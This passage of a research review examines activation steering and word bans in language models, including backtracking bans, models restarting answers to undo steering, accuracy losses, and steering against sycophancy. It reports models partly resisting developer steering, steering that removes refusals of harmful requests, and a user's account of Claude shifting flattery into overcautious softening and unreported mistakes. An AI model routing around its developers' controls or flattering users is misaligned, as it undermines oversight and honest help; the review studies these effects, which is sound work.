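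The strength s runs from 0 to 1. The program divides the probability by 10 when s is 0.1 and by 10 billion when s is 1. If the model picks the same token again, the program lets the phrase through. The method allows a phrase when the model has no good alternative, so a phrase that survives is not a case of suppressed behaviour coming back by another route. Going back also avoids a fault of ordinary token bans, which block the first token of a phrase even when the model was about to write something else.

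The best controlled comparison uses the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the obvious clue words listed on a card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on 194 Italian cards. They compared a prompt listing the forbidden words with two kinds of ban. One blocked every token that matched the stem of a forbidden word, and the other made the model go back and try again whenever it produced a complete forbidden word. They also steered the smaller model away from SAE features linked to the forbidden words. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

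| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Ban on word stems | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Ban with backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Without any restriction, Gemma avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of cards. SAE steering therefore had some effect, but most of its failures were incomplete suppression, with the forbidden words still appearing in many descriptions. Under the bans, almost all the remaining violations were descriptions that gave away the answer by using the target word, which the prompt hadn't told the models to avoid. gpt-oss-20b did this more often under a ban than without one. With the usual clues blocked, it sometimes used the target word because that was the one obvious word still available.

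The descriptions kept their meaning. Candussio and colleagues had a second model read each one and checked whether the target was among its ten most likely guesses. With Gemma as both writer and guesser, the target was among them for 11.3% of descriptions written under the prompt, 17.0% of those written with backtracking and 21.1% of those written with SAE steering. These rates are low because the models guessed badly. Descriptions written under the ban conveyed the meaning no worse than those written under the prompt, and may have conveyed it better because the ban pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases. But the task was to convey the meaning, so the experiment shows that models can replace banned words when asked to. It doesn't show how often they do so when the developer wants to suppress the idea itself.

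Substitution also requires an alternative. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that bans the model's most likely token each time it is about to start a new word, so it has to use the second most likely. Gemma-3-12B still solved 81% of 100 grade-school maths problems under a version of this ban. The effect differed greatly between models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B still solved 48% of the problems it had solved without the ban, compared with 8% for the version without instruction tuning. Every model scored zero or nearly zero on a test of writing Python functions, because Python has no synonyms for words such as "def" and "return".

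The maths results may overstate how flexibly the models rephrase, since a second choice can sometimes be the same word capitalised or split into smaller tokens. The failure on code is clearer, because when only one word will work and it is banned, the model writes broken code.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with prompts. They told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a certain word. Forbidding the correct answer made the odds of giving it more than 1,000 times lower than forbidding a wrong answer did. With no other correct word available, the models often gave a false answer.

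The suppression could also affect words that weren't forbidden. About 35 of the model's 1,057 components were enough to produce it, and many of them followed crude rules. When Wang and colleagues forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "California" with 96.3% probability. When they also described the assistant as being "from California" earlier in the prompt, the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer, because components that suppress forbidden words had reacted to "California".

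Prompts can also backfire by making a forbidden word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested 2,500 prompts that each forbade a single word. Instructions that failed lowered the word's probability much less than those that worked, or not at all. In some cases naming the word made it more likely, so a developer might do better to describe what the model should write instead. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar rebound from about 5,000 prompts, measured in the probabilities of single English tokens rather than in finished answers. Both papers describe suppression failing or backfiring, not a behaviour returning by another route, because the forbidden word itself comes back.

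### Correcting course in the middle of an answer

A steered model processes its own output as it writes, and sometimes corrects it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions, it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation, although the steering was still on. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, up from 0 for the first, but it included a stray reference to optics.

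The researchers set the strength of each steering vector so that first attempts scored about 30. A judge model then identified explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused the restarts, but they were rare even in the largest model.

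Restarts were most common at a strength just below the usual setting. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. Vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar restart rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on SAE features.

The model doesn't have to detect the edit to its activations to restart an answer, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues showed this in a control experiment. They inserted the opening of steered answers as if the model had written it, then let the model continue without steering. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% for the matched steered answers. Steering also makes correction harder: corrections succeeded about 95% of the time without steering and about 50% with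 it.

What happens after a restart also depends partly on the text. In 447 cases, the researchers had the steered model continue from three different starting points and compared how relevant its next passage was.

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own corrected text | 54.5 |

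Ordinary on-topic text produced a little under half of the improvement. The model's own correction may be a better reminder of the question, or making the correction may activate other internal processes. The activity of 26 SAE features differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Holding those features at zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while holding random features at zero didn't reduce successful corrections. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them.

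A prompt had a much larger effect. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject whenever it noticed it was drifting off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user's instruction could therefore weaken a developer's steering, at least when the steering produces something the user has told the model to watch for. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't make its corrections more successful.

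Models may recover more often than these numbers show, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and not cases where a model drifts back to the subject without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure but dropped it when human raters gave much lower scores than the judge.

The experiment also differs from an attempt to remove a habit because it steered models off topic, which leaves obvious mistakes in the text. A model steered away from flattery writes a plainer answer that still addresses the question, so it has less to correct. It might still drift back towards flattery for some other reason, but a 3.8% recovery rate from talk of body positions is very weak evidence of whether it would.

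### Does the usable range shrink in larger models?

A model can also resist steering by giving the right answer until the steering is strong enough to make it break down. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test of this on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Claude built a steering vector for the test from the difference between "owl" and "hawk", and the steered models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (the correct answer is a falcon). The test measured how often each model said "owl" and how many of five simple coding questions it got wrong as the steering strength increased.

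The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they gave the false answer and could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, about a planet and a capital city, gave a similar pattern in the three smallest models, with the range narrowing as model size increased. In the capital question, the vector pushed the answer from Canberra towards Sydney.

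Three questions and one simple kind of vector are too little evidence for the author's conclusion that steering may soon stop working on capable models. One reply suggested editing more layers, and another suggested that larger models represent facts in more complicated shapes that a straight push misses. The author suspected that larger models store well-known facts redundantly across many layers, so that one edit can't override them. A third reply suggested self-repair as the cause. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and its results show no sign that the models noticed the steering or corrected themselves.

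Other evidence on size is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive activation addition became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. But Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that steering summaries worked better in larger models and damaged their text less. The difference between the tasks may matter, because a summary can be more or less cheerful, while the capital of Australia is a fact that the model has learned from many sources. The owl test is therefore better evidence about forcing a false belief than about changing an assistant's manner.

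### Does the tendency reappear in a different form?

Rerouting would be most worrying if the developer didn't measure the new behaviour. An assistant might stop praising its users and start giving in to them, so that a test for praise showed an improvement while the sycophancy continued. The main report of this comes from a single user, Stefan Coetzee, a site-reliability engineer who spent several months trying to make Claude models less accommodating. He borrows the term "symptom substitution" for what happened.

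Coetzee first banned a list of phrases, such as "great question", and used a program to block any reply containing one and make the model rewrite it. According to the report, the model then showed the same tendency in its stance, for example by softening its claims or being overcautious. Coetzee next told the model to hold a position unless there was new evidence against it. The model later accepted a mistaken analogy without checking it and built an analysis on it. The log contains seven incidents, none of which the model reported.

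This is weak evidence for substitution, mainly because the report has no count of the deeper problems from before the phrases were banned. Claude may have softened its claims just as often before the ban, and Coetzee may have noticed only once the obvious flattery was gone. The log is also inconsistent, since Coetzee writes that the vocabulary was clean in the first six incidents, but one of them is a banned kind of word that got past the filter. Claude helped to write the report, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with AI help.

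Even if the pattern is real, it may be incomplete suppression. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which Coetzee cites, found that praise and agreement correspond to separate directions that researchers can steer independently. If so, banning praise would leave agreement unchanged, without shifting the tendency into another form. Coetzee's interventions were instructions and a text filter, so they provide no direct evidence about steering or logit bias.

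The report proposes a useful experiment in which researchers would run the same model with no restriction, with only the phrases banned, and with the phrases banned and instructions about its stance added. In each condition they would count banned phrases, measure how often the model gives way under pressure, and plant false assumptions to see whether it accepts them. If substitution occurs, the model should give way more often when only the phrases are banned than when nothing is. Coetzee also suggests a condition that suppresses sycophancy in the activations, which would show whether direct intervention and prompting differ in how much substitution they cause.

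### How far is "tend to be routed around" justified?

Word bans are the clearest case of a suppressed behaviour coming back by another route. Banning a token leaves the rest of the model's computation unchanged, so if the context calls for a meaning that can be expressed another way, the model will probably use a substitute. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown. When there is no substitute, the model tends to make mistakes instead. Prompting the model not to use a word also leaves it free to paraphrase, so with either method, a developer who wants to remove an idea has to test for the idea as well as the word.

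It is more accurate to say that later layers partly offset the suppression of a behaviour than that they bring the behaviour back. Removing a component often changes the output less than its direct contribution would suggest, but in many cases this is because of normalisation or components that were already opposing it, neither of which gives the behaviour a new route. The results also come mostly from short factual tasks, so they don't justify assuming that later layers will undo a vector that steers an assistant's manner.

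In these experiments, models correct themselves too rarely to call it a tendency, unless a prompt encourages it. Self-correction may become more common as models get better at noticing errors in their own text. The largest model in the main study dates from 2024 and is far less capable than those of late 2026.

The claim that a suppressed tendency returns in a different form is still a hypothesis. No controlled experiment covered here shows one form of a behaviour increasing because another was suppressed. Developers have good reason to test for this, because a measure that tracks only the suppressed form would miss it.

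## How much accuracy and coherence is lost?

A steered model can lose almost none of its correct answers or more than half of them, depending on the steering method, its strength and the task. In one study, steering with a commercial tool at its default strength led to scores 14 to 20 points lower on a knowledge test than prompting did. In another, a researcher chose each steering strength to preserve scores on certain benchmarks. When retested on those benchmarks, most of the chosen settings stayed within three points of the unsteered model, but they lost an average of ten points on maths problems that the researcher had not used to choose the strengths.

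### A steering tool at its default strength

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into edits to a model's activations. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a target value for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B with 14 behaviours, including humour, concision, empathy and deliberate ambiguity.

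The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and had to reason in writing before choosing an option. They answered every question under four conditions for each behaviour: with no instruction about behaviour, with a prompt asking for it, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini scored the written reasoning from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence.

| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
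|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

On the smaller model, the typical Auto Steer answer scored about 2 for coherence, which means that a reader can pick out some relevant ideas but the text keeps breaking down.

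Prompting looks harmless here partly because it changed behaviour so little. It raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 and 0.48. The study therefore doesn't show how much harm a prompt would do if it changed behaviour as much as Auto Steer did, though the combined condition on the smaller model gives a partial answer. That condition produced the strongest behaviour of all and still kept more accuracy than Auto Steer alone, so expressing a behaviour more strongly doesn't have to reduce accuracy further.

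### Why humour cost more than concision

The losses varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy under Auto Steer stayed at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive writing, but fell to 33.3% for emotional writing, 32.2% for humour and 24.7% for educational writing. On the larger model, steering towards motivational writing reduced accuracy to 36.3%.

The likely reason is that answers to exam questions are already formal and analytical. Without steering, they scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism and 1.0 for humour. Setting a feature to a target value, as clamping does, changes the activations most where the feature was absent, so steering towards humour makes a large change while the model is working out a chemistry problem. Educational writing doesn't fit this explanation well, because clear explanations already suit exam questions. Auto Steer may have picked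 damaging features for it.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the losses to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because prompts asking for the same behaviours didn't lower accuracy. This argument is less convincing because those prompts had only a weak effect, but the results of combining prompting with steering support it. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer raised accuracy for educational writing on the smaller model from 24.7% to 50.9%.

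Some of the measured loss may come from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. The models had to put their choice in an answer tag, and the researchers counted any answer without a valid tag as wrong. Missing tags were much more common in incoherent answers. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the score for educational writing could come from a model that had lost all its knowledge or from one that often failed to finish in the required form. Neither would give a user a usable answer, but the second problem might be much easier to fix.

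Other steering studies have found the same problem, which also affects tests of forced formats. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that Qwen2.5-3B often solved maths problems correctly but wrote the answer in the wrong format, which greatly lowered its score under strict marking. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), Bhandari and Wade corrected the program that read their models' maths answers. This changed the marks on 1,644 answers and showed that one Llama run, which had appeared to lose too much accuracy, was acceptable.

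### Does incoherent text mean wrong answers?

In Sprejer and colleagues' data, less coherent answers were more often wrong. The correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual answers was 0.30 on the smaller model and 0.31 on the larger one. Accuracy rose from 30 to 35% for answers with a coherence score near 1 to between 70 and 90% for those with a score of 5.

They conclude that steering disrupts the computation behind the reasoning as well as the wording. That is plausible, but the correlation has other possible causes. Missing answer tags would produce part of it, and a hard question may lead to both muddled reasoning and a wrong answer even without steering. The correlation is also modest, since at 0.3, coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether answers were right. A fall in coherence is a good warning sign, but many fully coherent answers were wrong,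 so a coherence score can't replace an accuracy test.

### Choosing a strength within a loss budget

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the steering strength that Goodfire recommends. Raj instead looked for the strongest steering that kept accuracy losses within a limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). These tests used the same seven behaviours and four models as the search for the best layer.

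For each strength, Raj estimated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of all three intervals stayed within the budget. Of the acceptable strengths, the rule picked the one with the largest change in behaviour, and it could pick zero. Suppose a developer has these results, where the last two columns describe whichever benchmark did worst:

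| Strength | Behaviour gain (points) | Measured accuracy change | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 15 | −5.1 | −7.0 |

With a loss budget of one point, the rule gives a strength of 0.5. It excludes a strength of 1 because the data are consistent with a loss as large as 2.1 points, even though the measured loss is only 0.8. A three-point budget allows a strength of 1, and a five-point budget allows 1.5.

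Raj then tested each chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed only if it changed the behaviour in the intended direction by more than chance would explain and kept all three benchmarks within the budget under the same strict rule. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Passed the retest | Share that passed |
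|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With the one-point budget, only 9 of the 56 combinations (16%) ended up with a setting that worked. The rule chose no steering for 32 combinations. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 kept accuracy within the budget.

The other 15 settings may not have caused serious damage. One point on a test of 1,500 questions is 15 answers, so a harmless setting can easily exceed the limit by chance. The rule also favours the strongest setting that passes, which tends to be close to the limit and may have passed the first time by luck. Raj acknowledges that the strict confidence bounds may account for some of the failures. The results at three points are more useful to a developer. They show that steering can produce a modest, repeatable change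 in behaviour with a small loss on the benchmarks used to tune it.

### Losses on tasks the budget didn't protect

The loss was larger on other tasks. Raj tested the settings chosen under the three-point budget on 64 maths problems from GSM8K, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. The fall was statistically clear for only 14 of the 56 settings. Because every setting used the same 64 problems, the average is also less certain than one from 56 separate tests.

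Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.6%. It rose more when the steering was stronger relative to the activations, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusing requests, 7 of 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same was true of 5 of 24 answers when the model was steered towards hallucination.

A loss budget therefore protects only what the developer measures. Someone steering a maths tutor should include maths problems in the protected set and have the model write out its solutions as it would for a student.

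### Why multiple-choice tests can miss the damage

Much of the gap between Raj's benchmark losses and GSM8K losses may come from how the tests work. A multiple-choice test can take the model's answer from a single next-token prediction, so steering that affects only the last token position acts once. When the model writes a solution, the steering acts again on every new token, and any mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens.

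When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried, so the benchmark couldn't detect the damage. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar collapse on MMLU when its comparison methods steered every token, and the models began to write fragments of web addresses.

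Sprejer and colleagues also used MMLU, but their models wrote out their reasoning with steering on throughout, whereas Raj scored only which option the model chose. The two sets of results therefore come from quite different tests, and the one with written reasoning is closer to how people use an assistant.

Steering doesn't always make written answers much less accurate. Bhandari and Wade steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards a more positive or negative tone, usually at the strength that gave half of the largest effect they could get. Accuracy on written GSM8K solutions fell by 2 to 5 points. They used a weaker effect if the loss reached 10 points, so these losses are for moderate steering. Storing the model's weights at 8-bit precision to save memory did not noticeably change the loss. In Mistral-7B, 4-bit storage alone lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, far more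 than steering did.

### How strength and direction change the cost

Auto Steer and Raj also differ in steering strength and choice of direction. No experiment changes these factors one at a time between the two studies, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Raj's settings moved the probability of the target answer by about 12 points on average, while Auto Steer often took humour or emotion from almost absent to very obvious. A developer who needs a change as large as Auto Steer's would probably lose more than Raj reports.

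When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards "evil", MMLU accuracy fell as the steering strength rose. Steering can also fail abruptly. Bhandari and Wade could shorten four models' reasoning by only 12 to 30% before the models began returning empty answers. Lengthening the reasoning worked more smoothly, until the answers ran on to the 2,048-token limit.

The point of collapse also differed between models. The strongest push towards longer reasoning without collapse was about 15% of the typical activation's length in Qwen2.5-7B and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore has to find the limit for each model, and should also count failed answers, because an average over only the successful ones can look normal near the collapse.

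The steering method can affect accuracy as much as the steering strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The least damaging lost only about 3 points on MMLU. The second lost 4 points when steering towards compassion but 16 when steering towards honesty. It moved activations that fell on the wrong side of a boundary, and on this model the honesty boundary put ordinary neutral text on that side, so the method kept correcting text that had nothing wrong with it. The third lost 7 to 13 points at its normal setting and scored below random guessing at high strengths.

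### How a steering vector interferes with a task

Steering can give the later layers activations that don't occur in normal use. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the losses by assuming that these layers perform worse the further the activations move from their usual region. This assumption fits the usual pattern of small losses followed by collapse but doesn't identify what goes wrong inside the model.

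Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, give a more specific account for one kind of steering. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to read by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. Some methods add the steering vector r to the query, which changes the score of each earlier token j:

new score = old score + λ × (r · key of token j) / √d

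Here λ is the steering strength and d is the number of dimensions in the head. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Suppose a maths problem contains the number "30", with a score of 3, and an unimportant word, with a score of 1. The head gives them 88% and 12% of its attention. If steering raises the unimportant word's score by 1.5 and leaves the other unchanged, the shares become 62% and 38%, and the model is more likely to fail to use the number.

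On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from those tokens, more so at higher strengths. Preventing every shift in attention also largely removed the steering effect. When Luo and colleagues removed only the parts of the vector that drew attention away from the important tokens, the loss of ability became five to seven times smaller, and steering kept more than 95% of its effect. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes much of the damage from steering queries. Adding a vector to the residual stream also changes the keys and everything else the layers compute, so misdirected attention may explain less of the loss in that case.

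### When steering raises scores

Steering sometimes improves accuracy, as a learned logit bias did for maths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning often produced strong gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. Vectors made by averaging activations have smaller and less reliable effects. In *RealControlBench*, the best of several steering methods raised scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 0.7 to 3.2 points on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A developer should expect smaller gains, because the best method was picked after the scores were known.

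The gains also didn't carry over reliably to harder problems. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, one method raised Qwen3-8B's score from three correct answers to eight (10% to 26.7%) but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from two to one. *Angular Steering* also reports some scores above the unsteered model's, but its tests had only 100 questions each, so small gains could be due to chance.

Prompts had mixed effects in *RealControlBench* too. Asking for better reasoning raised Llama's MATH500 score by 3.6 points but lowered the other two models' scores by 2.1 and 2.5. Asking for shorter reasoning cut its length by 30 to 42% and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. On Llama, the steering method that shortened reasoning most cut it by 23%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. The prompt shortened reasoning more, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

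Steering can help most when a model already has an ability but something interferes with it. For example, models tend to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to ignore an argument's content and focus on its logical form. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3% with steering and 69.9% when prompted to reason step by step, on a measure that penalises this bias. Moderate steering left the text fluent, but stronger steering sharply lowered scores on factual tasks because it suppressed the content those tasks depend on.

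Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested where such gains occur by building steering vectors automatically from three models' mistakes. For each question a model got wrong, they subtracted the activation with the model's answer from the activation with the correct answer. Steering with the average difference raised accuracy by 10.1 points on tests of social bias, 5.2 on moral judgements and 34.8 on two alignment tests (truthfulness and sycophancy). The sycophancy test rewards a model for disagreeing with the user, so it doesn't show whether the model still agrees when the user is right.

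The same approach did little to improve scores on science questions and law school admission tests for two of the three models. The third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gained about 4 points on each test, but it had started well below the others. Cui and Chen note that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing only one set of constants in the network. That may be enough to change which of two familiar answers a model prefers, but it is unlikely to supply missing knowledge, as Bas and Novak also argued.

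Most of Cui and Chen's vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by two points or less, but the ones that brought the largest gains lowered it by more. On Nous-Hermes-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, three versions of the truthfulness vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8, 17 and 21 points, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 9, 13 and 21 points. Sycophancy vectors, at strengths of up to 32, lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 points across the three models. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss for the truthfulness and sycophancy vectors to 9 points. Cui and Chen recommend using a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for tasks it wasn't built for.

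## What happens to sycophancy and to honest agreement?

Steering can make a model less honest with its users in two ways. Steering for some other purpose can make it more sycophantic, and steering against sycophancy can make it less willing to agree with users who are right. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, and prompting against sycophancy can cause it too. More selective steering methods seem to preserve more of this honest agreement, but most tests of them are small. In current frontier models, a prompt that demands strict accuracy greatly reduces sycophancy but often makes the model ignore the user's feelings. A prompt that also asks for proportionate warmth mostly avoids this problem.

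### Steering for another purpose

Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests can also make it more sycophantic. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of side effects on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that the steered models agreed more uncritically with users and did more to prolong conversations. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, but these also include favouring particular brands and claiming human traits, so the figure may not describe sycophancy.

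One possible reason is that refusing a request and contradicting a user both mean not giving people what they want, so a vector that removes refusals may also remove disagreement. But reducing sycophancy doesn't reliably bring refusals back. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers and added an SAE feature during training to limit how much sycophancy they learned. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, was 62.0% less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning, but it refused harmful requests only 2.1% more often, and the smallest model refused them less often.

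Sycophancy may also be easier to raise than to lower. Wang and colleagues steered their smallest, 2-billion-parameter model in both directions at equal strength. Steering towards sycophancy made 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic, while steering away made 57.4% of its sycophantic answers independent. The larger models showed a similar asymmetry.

Steering towards an agreeable persona doesn't necessarily raise sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for the roles of peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator had small and inconsistent effects on Gemma 2 27B. Only the collaborator vector clearly raised sycophancy in more than one of three repetitions, and the increase was slight. The results on Qwen 3 32B are harder to interpret because that model already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, leaving little room for an increase. Training may have a stronger effect than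 steering. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training models to be warmer can make them less reliable and more sycophantic.

### Putting both sides of a question to the model

If a test only counts how often a model agrees with doubtful claims, a model that disagrees with everything gets a perfect score. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) avoided this by presenting each topic to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from both sides. For example, the user said cats are better than dogs in one conversation and dogs are better than cats in another. The prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat and to answer YES or NO before explaining.

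Asking about both sides also separates sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so its high agreement rate alone would have wrongly suggested sycophancy.

The 25 topics included 13 matters of opinion, six common misconceptions and six settled facts. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and Buchan classed these as sycophantic. On the settled facts, it rejected the false statements and usually agreed with the true ones.

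Buchan then built a difference-of-averages vector pointing from agreement to disagreement and added it at layer 8 with a steering strength of 2.

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Reduction with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True statements about settled facts | 95.7% | 14.3% |

The reductions are relative to the starting rate, so agreement on the sycophantic topics fell to about 10%. The model also became less willing to agree that the Earth is round, that vaccines don't cause autism and that the moon landing was real.

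The size of this second loss is uncertain. The 14.3% figure comes from Buchan's comparison of statements with similar starting rates. Buchan also reports a 20% reduction for true statements, averaged differently. In a separate test of several steering strengths, agreement with true statements fell to 72% at the same setting. With only six true statements, a few changed answers can move the average a lot.

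The vector therefore suppresses agreement in general, but it suppresses sycophantic agreement much more easily. Buchan could predict the effect of steering on each topic from how often the unsteered model agreed with each side. The lower of those two rates correlated with the effect at 0.88, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Buchan notes that this measure may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is. If a model will agree with either side, its answer is probably easy to change.

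Buchan also compared the model's activations before sycophantic agreement with those before factual agreement. The two sets varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The model's activations therefore contained information that could separate the two kinds of agreement, but steering with this vector didn't use it. Buchan suggests that individual attention heads might separate them better than the residual stream does.

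These results come from one small model. On Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, a drop too small to test for side effects.

### Changing the framing instead

Buchan also ran the test without telling the model to act as a friend. With no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% under a neutral prompt and to 2% under a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. The model still agreed with the true statements 100% of the time under the neutral prompt. Changing the prompt therefore reduced sycophancy at least as much as steering did.

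This was an easy case for prompting because the original prompt had caused the sycophancy. Buchan only had to remove its request for "your genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". Prompting is harder when the instruction has to counteract pressure from an insistent user.

Steering did more harm under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. At half the main strength, it lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Under the casual prompt, the same strength lowered it by only 3%. The difference may be smaller, though, because Buchan's test of several strengths also used the casual prompt and found 78% agreement at that strength.

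### Does the model still accept good evidence?

A model should also change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. Ma and colleagues measured this separately from giving in to pressure. They asked models a question, then either objected without giving a reason or supplied a reference note that supported the correct answer. They calculated two rates:

yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / answers right at first

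updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers wrong at first

A good model yields rarely and updates often. The four models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, yielded 17% to 74% of the time on average and updated 54% to 64% of the time. All four accepted the evidence in a note less often when the user presented the same note as their own view.

Ma and colleagues tested training and steering as ways to reduce sycophancy, but did not test prompting. Their strongest evidence of harm comes from training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure on a fact-checking test, its yielding rate fell by 32.9 points and its updating rate fell by 53.7 points. The test has only two answers, true and false, so a model that learns never to switch also can't correct a wrong answer.

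Training a model to yield less to pressure doesn't always make it worse at updating on evidence. On questions about little-known people and places, this kind of training lowered Llama's yielding rate by 41.9 points and raised its updating rate by 9.6. But updating got worse on at least one measure in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset where training reduced yielding, though sometimes by only a point or two. Training models to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time still made at least one measure worse in 7 of 16 combinations.

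Steering had smaller effects. When Ma and colleagues steered attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B against yielding, the yielding rate fell by 11.1 points. The updating rate fell by 2.7 points for neutral reference notes and by 5.3 for notes presented as the user's view. They tested steering only on TruthfulQA, with about 120 questions, so these changes reflect only a small number of answers.

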